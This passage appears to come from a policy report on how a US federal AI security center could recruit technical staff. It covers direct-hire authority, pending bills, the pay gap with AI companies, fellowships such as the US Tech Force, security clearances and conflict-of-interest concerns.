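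Pooled hiring divides that burden among agencies. If the center and several other agencies all wanted evaluation engineers, each could contribute experts and then hire from the shared certificate. *CX hiring pilot*, a Biden administration account of a cross-agency round for customer experience specialists, reports that 44 applicants qualified, agencies selected half of them, and 17 accepted. In early 2024, OPM set a goal of 700 hires from 28 pooled rounds by September 2025, an average of 25 per round.

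Pooling works best when the jobs are the same, though. In the 2019 pilots, experts from different offices insisted on extra skills for each sub-role, and tracking those skills became a burden for everyone involved. An engineer who tests whether attackers can hijack an AI agent and one who measures a model's knowledge of pathogens might both be called "evaluation engineers" but need different interviews. An ordinary pooled round would also bring back the ranking and veterans' preference that the center now skips.

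The most practical choice for the center is probably a hybrid that the US Digital Service describes. In this hybrid, an agency uses direct hire, but its experts set the criteria and conduct a single pass/fail interview. The engineer would get the same salary by any of these routes.

### Changes to the hiring rules

The AI direct hire authority is already in force. OPM's memo of December 29, 2023, covers IT specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers and program analysts, among others, according to MeriTalk's *OPM authorizes direct hire authority for AI roles*. The center therefore already has most of the benefit of this reform. But the authority is easy to lose, because OPM can withdraw it without Congress's approval before it expires in 2028.

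The Chance to Compete Act of 2024, also law, requires agencies to favor technical assessments over applicants' descriptions of themselves. Brown-Heidenreich and Zwetsloot warn that its effect will depend on retraining HR staff and adopting new systems, and they want Congress to demand quarterly progress reports. Government Executive (2025) reports that the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both pushed for skills-based hiring, and that this means rewriting basic job requirements across the government. The act should matter more to agencies that hire competitively than to the center, because direct hire skips the ranking stage that better assessments would improve.

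Members of both parties introduced the *AI Talent Act* (2025) in the House and Senate in December 2025. It would let agencies and components such as NIST set up talent teams to write better job announcements, organize expert assessments and share lists of eligible candidates. OPM could create a central team to run pooled hiring and would have to build an online platform for sharing assessments. After five years, agencies could no longer rely mainly on applicants' automated self-assessments unless their chief human capital officer justified a waiver and OPM published it.

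Most of the bill permits changes without requiring them, and much of what it permits is already legal. It could still help, because the US Digital Service found that agencies wanted written authorization before they would copy the pilots, and a cautious HR office is less likely to doubt an act of Congress than a memo. But the bill counts a résumé review "conducted or informed by" an expert as an examination. An agency could comply by having an expert glance over the résumés, although the pilots suggest that this lets through many people who would fail an interview.

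Representative Sara Jacobs, the lead House sponsor, said when introducing the bill that private employers "can hire faster and pay more" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2025). The bill addresses only hiring, not pay. By June 2026 it had not moved beyond the House Oversight Committee, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us.

Representative Jay Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would put the center into law. It would let the Commerce Department appoint up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals without regard to the laws on appointment, job classification and pay. The department could pay them as much as the vice president. They would not need to fit a General Schedule grade, so the problem that nearly kept the Pentagon from hiring Jack Cable could not arise. The bill would also require yearly reports on gaps in the center's staffing and authorize $20 million a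 year, twice the current budget. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 in June 2026. Obernolte offered amendments to remove the limit of 15 experts and to raise the authorization to $100 million, but withdrew both. He told the committee that nobody yet knew the right numbers, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In August the tracker PolicyRisk still listed the bill as in committee. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a broader House bill would give the center $300 million over three years and let it pay technical experts above the normal limits. That bill is far more contentious because it would also override state AI laws. Any of these bills not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

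### Procedure or pay

Pahlka told the Senate that the government's procedures drive away more willing technologists than its salaries do. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, agrees that the procedures are bad. But Mahmood thinks direct hire has made it easier to select candidates, and that attracting suitable ones remains "a greater challenge".

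By Mahmood's figures, federal pay is well below pay at AI companies. The top General Schedule salary in 2025 was $195,200, which was also the top of the range in CAISI's December vacancy. The top Executive Schedule salary was $250,600, but that schedule covers only a small number of senior posts, most of which need Senate confirmation. The median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000. New federal employees may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, so someone who joins from a fast-growing AI company could give up future gains as well as salary.

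Under current rules, agencies can pay bonuses of up to 25 percent of salary, or 50 percent with OPM approval, but total pay cannot exceed $250,600. An engineer at the top of the General Schedule could therefore get at most $55,400 extra, and would still earn about half the industry median. Mahmood suggests that OPM allow higher pay through critical position pay, an existing exception for a particular post that an agency could not otherwise fill with someone who has the necessary expertise.

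Mahmood also wants Congress to create a "Highly Qualified AI Experts" authority, modeled on one the Pentagon has. Each agency head or chief AI officer could hire up to 20 people outside the normal hiring rules and pay them more than the regular range for comparable jobs. The center might have to compete with the rest of the Commerce Department for those positions, whereas the 15 positions in Obernolte's bill would be reserved for it. Neither proposal would change the rules on selling shares.

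The SME-QA record gives Pahlka some support. Interior filled its posts without raising anyone's salary, and in a later U.S. Digital Service tally, 17 hiring actions had produced 406 selections and 274 accepted offers. But about a third of the selections did not lead to an accepted offer, and the tally doesn't include the reasons. The Interior recruits were also system administrators, whom AI companies were not competing to hire. Mahmood's case, too, is only partly about money. He writes that many top AI researchers choose an employer for its mission and startup atmosphere, which is close to Pahlka's view of why technologists would come to government. The Tech Force, a new federal fellowship program, drew 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month.

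Mahmood's account fits the center better than Pahlka's, because direct hire has already removed most of the procedure that Pahlka blames and the pay gap is still there. A count of the people who turned the center down, with their reasons, would settle the matter, but neither Pahlka nor Mahmood offers one. Obernolte's 15 posts could provide a partial test. If the center filled them easily after struggling to recruit through direct hire, their higher salaries would be the most likely explanation.

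## Fellowships and temporary posts as a way in

Obernolte's 15 posts will exist only if Congress passes his bill. Agencies can already hire outside experts temporarily, often without announcing a vacancy or ranking applicants. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) compares the three legal routes it considers most useful for getting AI security experts into government quickly.

Schedule A covers jobs for which OPM has decided that the usual examination of applicants is impracticable. Its categories include fellowships, exchanges with industry and any "critical hiring need", and OPM can add more without asking Congress. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers lend staff to an agency. Agencies can also appoint experts and consultants from any employer, including AI companies.

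NIST also hosts guest researchers, who work there under an agreement between NIST and their home institution. NRC associateships, which the National Academies run, mostly bring in recent PhDs to work alongside NIST scientists.

| Route | Employer | Who pays | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule A | The agency | The agency | Four years for fellowships, 60 days a year for a critical need |
| IPA | Usually the lending institution | Either side, or both | Two years, with one extension of up to two more |
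| Expert or consultant | The agency | The agency, unless the expert waives pay | Two years if more than half-time, none if occasional |
| Guest researcher | The home institution | Usually the home institution | Varies with the agreement |
| NRC associateship (postdoctoral) | NIST | NIST | Usually two years |

The IPA is attractive to a center with $10 million a year because the lender can pay the whole salary, and a foundation can cover the lender's costs. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that do AI safety research, would probably qualify as lenders. AI companies don't qualify, even if they are public benefit corporations.

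Consultants can come from AI companies, and those who waive federal pay can keep their company salary. But the rules forbid them to do the work of an agency's regular employees or to fill in during staff shortages. This seriously limits their use at a center whose regular employees test models. A consultant might advise on a new kind of evaluation but couldn't fill a vacancy on the evaluation team.

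These routes avoid the keyword screen but can still be slow. The institute reports that they routinely take three to six months, about as long as the average federal hire or longer. Lawyers on both sides have to agree on an IPA assignment, and the agency has to check that a consultant's duties stay within the rules.

In September 2026, none of the center's six teams was hiring, but NIST still listed NRC associateships with one of them, Applied Systems, which studies how AI performs in real workplaces. The associateships had application rounds in February and August. NIST's page lists none on the teams that test models for cyber or biological dangers.

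Horizon, the organization that Zwetsloot runs, uses philanthropic money to train people with technical backgrounds and help place them in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. A nonprofit that has employed a fellow for at least 90 days can lend them to an agency under the IPA, so a fellow could join the center at little cost to NIST. TechCongress, another private fellowship, places technologists in congressional offices. Its fellows can't fill a post at the center, though they may work on the bills that set its budget.

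### The record of earlier programs

President Biden's 2023 executive order started a recruitment drive called the AI Talent Surge. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) reports at least 172 hires in the first five months. Agencies made more than 150 of these themselves, and the special technology programs made 22. About 30 percent of the job announcements used direct hire. So the surge was mostly agencies hiring for themselves, with more publicity and somewhat faster procedures, and only a small part of it went through fellowships.

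LawAI's *US Tech Force* puts total hires after a year at around 250. The technology programs had planned 72 more hires by the end of August 2024, which would account for nearly all of the increase from the earlier total, so either the agencies' own hiring almost stopped or the two totals count different things. The task force wrote that recruits would help make powerful models safe, but it did not say how many went to the AI Safety Institute.

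The US Digital Corps offers the clearest path to a permanent job. Through it, the General Services Administration (GSA) hires people early in their careers and assigns them to an agency for two years, after which they move into a permanent federal post. The 2024 cohort had 70 fellows. The corps graduated its largest class yet in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*), but as of May 2026 it had not taken in a new class since President Trump returned to office.

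The Presidential Management Fellows program, which ended in 2025, was much larger and covered many professions. OPM chose the finalists (825 in 2024), and agencies decided whether to hire any. Over the program's last ten years, on average, half the finalists found no federal post. LawAI attributes this partly to the $8,000 fee that agencies paid OPM for each finalist they hired, and partly to hiring so slow that finalists may have gone elsewhere. OPM had already vetted these people, so better assessments would not have found them jobs.

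### The US Tech Force

In December 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, which is meant to hire 1,000 technologists a year for one- to two-year terms. Most are early in their careers, and all come in under Schedule A. OPM recruits and tests them, but the agencies must hire and pay for them, much as they did with the Presidential Management Fellows. About thirty companies, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir, signed up as partners. They can offer training, nominate their own employees and consider fellows for jobs afterward.

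OPM wanted 1,000 Tech Force hires by the end of March 2026 (Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025)). By late May it had about 200, only ten of whom had started work (FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026)). On November 17, OPM director Scott Kupor said that about 500 engineers were working at agencies (FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026)). That was half the goal, more than seven months after the deadline, but about twice the AI Talent Surge's total over a similar period, although that total included only AI-related jobs.

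Kupor's June memo to agency heads, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (2026), listed 3,529 qualified people whom agencies could hire immediately, 1,829 of them in technology. The delay came after OPM had finished its part. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW (*Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year*, 2026) that HR officials were confused about which rules applied. For instance, agencies normally have to give priority to laid-off federal employees, but not under the authority that Tech Force uses. The officials also weren't used to choosing people from a central list.

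Pete Waterman, who directs FedRAMP, GSA's program for approving cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that veterans' preference had made it hard to hire through Tech Force. He spent some time on administrative leave as a result. Schedule A had removed the ranking of applicants but evidently not the older rule on veterans' preference.

Most Tech Force fellows enter at grade 13 or 14 of the General Schedule, with advertised salaries of up to about $200,000, whereas the Digital Corps starts people at grade 9 and $86,000 in Washington. The first fellow to start at OPM had graduated from college only the year before. By contrast, a résumé reviewer at the Pentagon had put Jack Cable at grade 4. One person familiar with Tech Force told Nextgov/FCW that applicants lacked the experience usual at grade 14, so agencies seem to relax grading when political leaders want them to. Because OPM changed both procedure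 and pay at once, the program is also a poor test of which matters more.

There is no public sign that any of the 500 went to the center. At the launch, Fortune (2025) named Defense, Treasury, State and Energy among the departments that would take fellows, but not Commerce. LawAI notes that the program's listed projects mostly modernize the government's own systems, such as by building applications and updating data. Testing frontier models is not on the list, though LawAI thinks it would fit the program and might attract better applicants.

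Money would be a problem even if the center were eligible. By the ratio Egan and colleagues use for benefits and overhead, a fellow paid $150,000 to $200,000 would cost between $270,000 and $360,000 a year. Ten fellows would take up roughly a third of the center's budget. LawAI wants Congress to give agencies money specifically for Tech Force. According to Robles (2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*), Kupor is planning tracks for particular departments. One for Commerce could in principle include model testing.

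### Clearances, shares and short terms

Some of the center's work concerns national security, and staff who see classified material need a clearance, which only US citizens can get. The center itself employs only citizens. Yet noncitizens earned 59 percent of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022, according to White House figures cited by the Institute for Law & AI. The institute adds that the rules on past drug use may deter candidates from places like Silicon Valley.

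LawAI's main remedy for the delay is the interim clearance, which lets someone start work after an initial review while the full investigation continues. Agencies can already grant interim clearances but do so unevenly, perhaps because they overestimate the chance that they will eventually deny the full clearance. Political appointees have sometimes received clearances within days. Pahlka would recognize the agencies' caution, but there is some reason for it, since the full investigation might still show that someone already at work shouldn't have access to secrets.

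Company shares are harder to deal with. Technology companies pay many employees partly in restricted stock units, which vest, or become the employee's property, in stages. Someone who leaves for a government job usually forfeits the unvested units. A federal employee who keeps them risks breaking a criminal law against taking outside pay for government work.

In March 2026 the Justice Department decided that Tech Force members on unpaid leave from a company could generally keep the vesting schedules for their shares. Its *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) reasons that a company that awarded the shares earlier, on its standard terms, is not paying for the employee's government service. The analysis covers a large, publicly traded company with many kinds of customers, not the different arrangements common at start-ups. It also assumes, at OPM's request, that members would stay out of any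 matter affecting their employer.

That last assumption may work for an engineer who updates a benefits system. At the center, an engineer on leave from OpenAI could not test OpenAI's models, and might also be barred from testing a rival's model if the result could affect the value of OpenAI's shares. With only a handful of leading developers to test, that engineer might have little left to do. People who serve no more than 130 days a year can become "special government employees" and keep an outside salary, but they still cannot work on matters in which they have a financial interest.

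Short terms have an advantage in this field because knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly and most people who have it work outside government. But a fellow on a two-year term who waits six months after starting for a clearance loses a quarter of the time available for classified work. Tech Force also does not promise a permanent job at the end, unlike the Digital Corps.

LawAI proposes giving fellows noncompetitive eligibility, which would let an agency hire them into the competitive service without making them compete against the public, provided they meet the job's qualifications. Former Peace Corps volunteers already have this status for a limited period, and the president could extend it to Tech Force by executive order. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* that a House bill from November 2026 has a similar aim.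 The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### Company ties and outside funding

The strongest objections to Tech Force concern the managers its partner companies lend. OPM planned to recruit more than 100 of them, but only about 15 were in the pipeline in May. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington asks why the government is replacing technologists it pushed out with people "who may still be beholden to an outside employer". Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that he would not have allowed someone who held AI stock to advise the government on AI (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026).

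Kupor does not deny the risk, but he told Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*, that government too often lets a small risk outweigh a large benefit. He also said OPM would not put people from companies in a position to make procurement decisions. That limit addresses the worry about contracts better than the worry about advice, since a manager can favor an employer's technology without signing a contract. Kupor is a former venture capitalist, and CREW has also called for an investigation into his own possible financial conflicts of interest (CREW's *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest*).

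The administration's view of company ties also depends on the company. It dropped Collin Burns over a past job at Anthropic, yet Tech Force was set up to take managers still employed by OpenAI or xAI.

Critics make a related complaint about Horizon, that donors worried about AI catastrophe can sway policy by paying for the people who work on it. Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan. Fellows who enter an agency under the IPA must also follow broadly the same ethics rules as federal employees, including limits on later advising the organization that lent them about that work. But those rules cover financial interests, and the complaint is about a shared outlook, which disclosure forms would not reveal. The complaint is not limited to fellowships, since NIST's scientists also made it about Paul Christiano, who had an ordinary appointment.

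### What the detours leave in place

The Biden and Trump administrations, which agree on little, have both built special programs to get technologists past the ordinary hiring process. Newhouse (2026), in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*, notes that the Biden administration also used Kupor's methods, such as job postings shared among agencies. This is what one would expect if the ordinary process were as bad as Pahlka says. LawAI criticizes the same hiring delays as Pahlka, without citing her.

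The Tech Force delays support Pahlka's argument more directly. OPM had the legal authority, the candidates and White House backing, but the program still stalled in agency HR offices that were unsure what the rules allowed. A fellowship can skip the competition, but the same offices still have to process the appointment. Kupor wants agencies to hire more often from shared lists. If that becomes routine, Tech Force will have changed the ordinary hiring system a little. So far, the gains are small compared with the losses. Since Trump took office, the government has lost more than 16,500 people in IT roles, about 33 for every engineer Tech Force had brought in by November.

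The center already has direct-hire authority, so its main gain from these routes could be IPA staff whose salaries someone else pays. That would get around its budget limits, but Pahlka's argument is not about budgets.

Temporary staff are also easy to lose. The Presidential Innovation Fellows, senior technologists whom GSA places in agencies for a year, were among those the administration dismissed in February 2025, and GSA has since had to recruit a new class, as FedScoop reports. Either side can end an IPA assignment at any time, though the expert would at least have a job to go back to. A lender might well recall its experts in an AI emergency, when it would need them itself.
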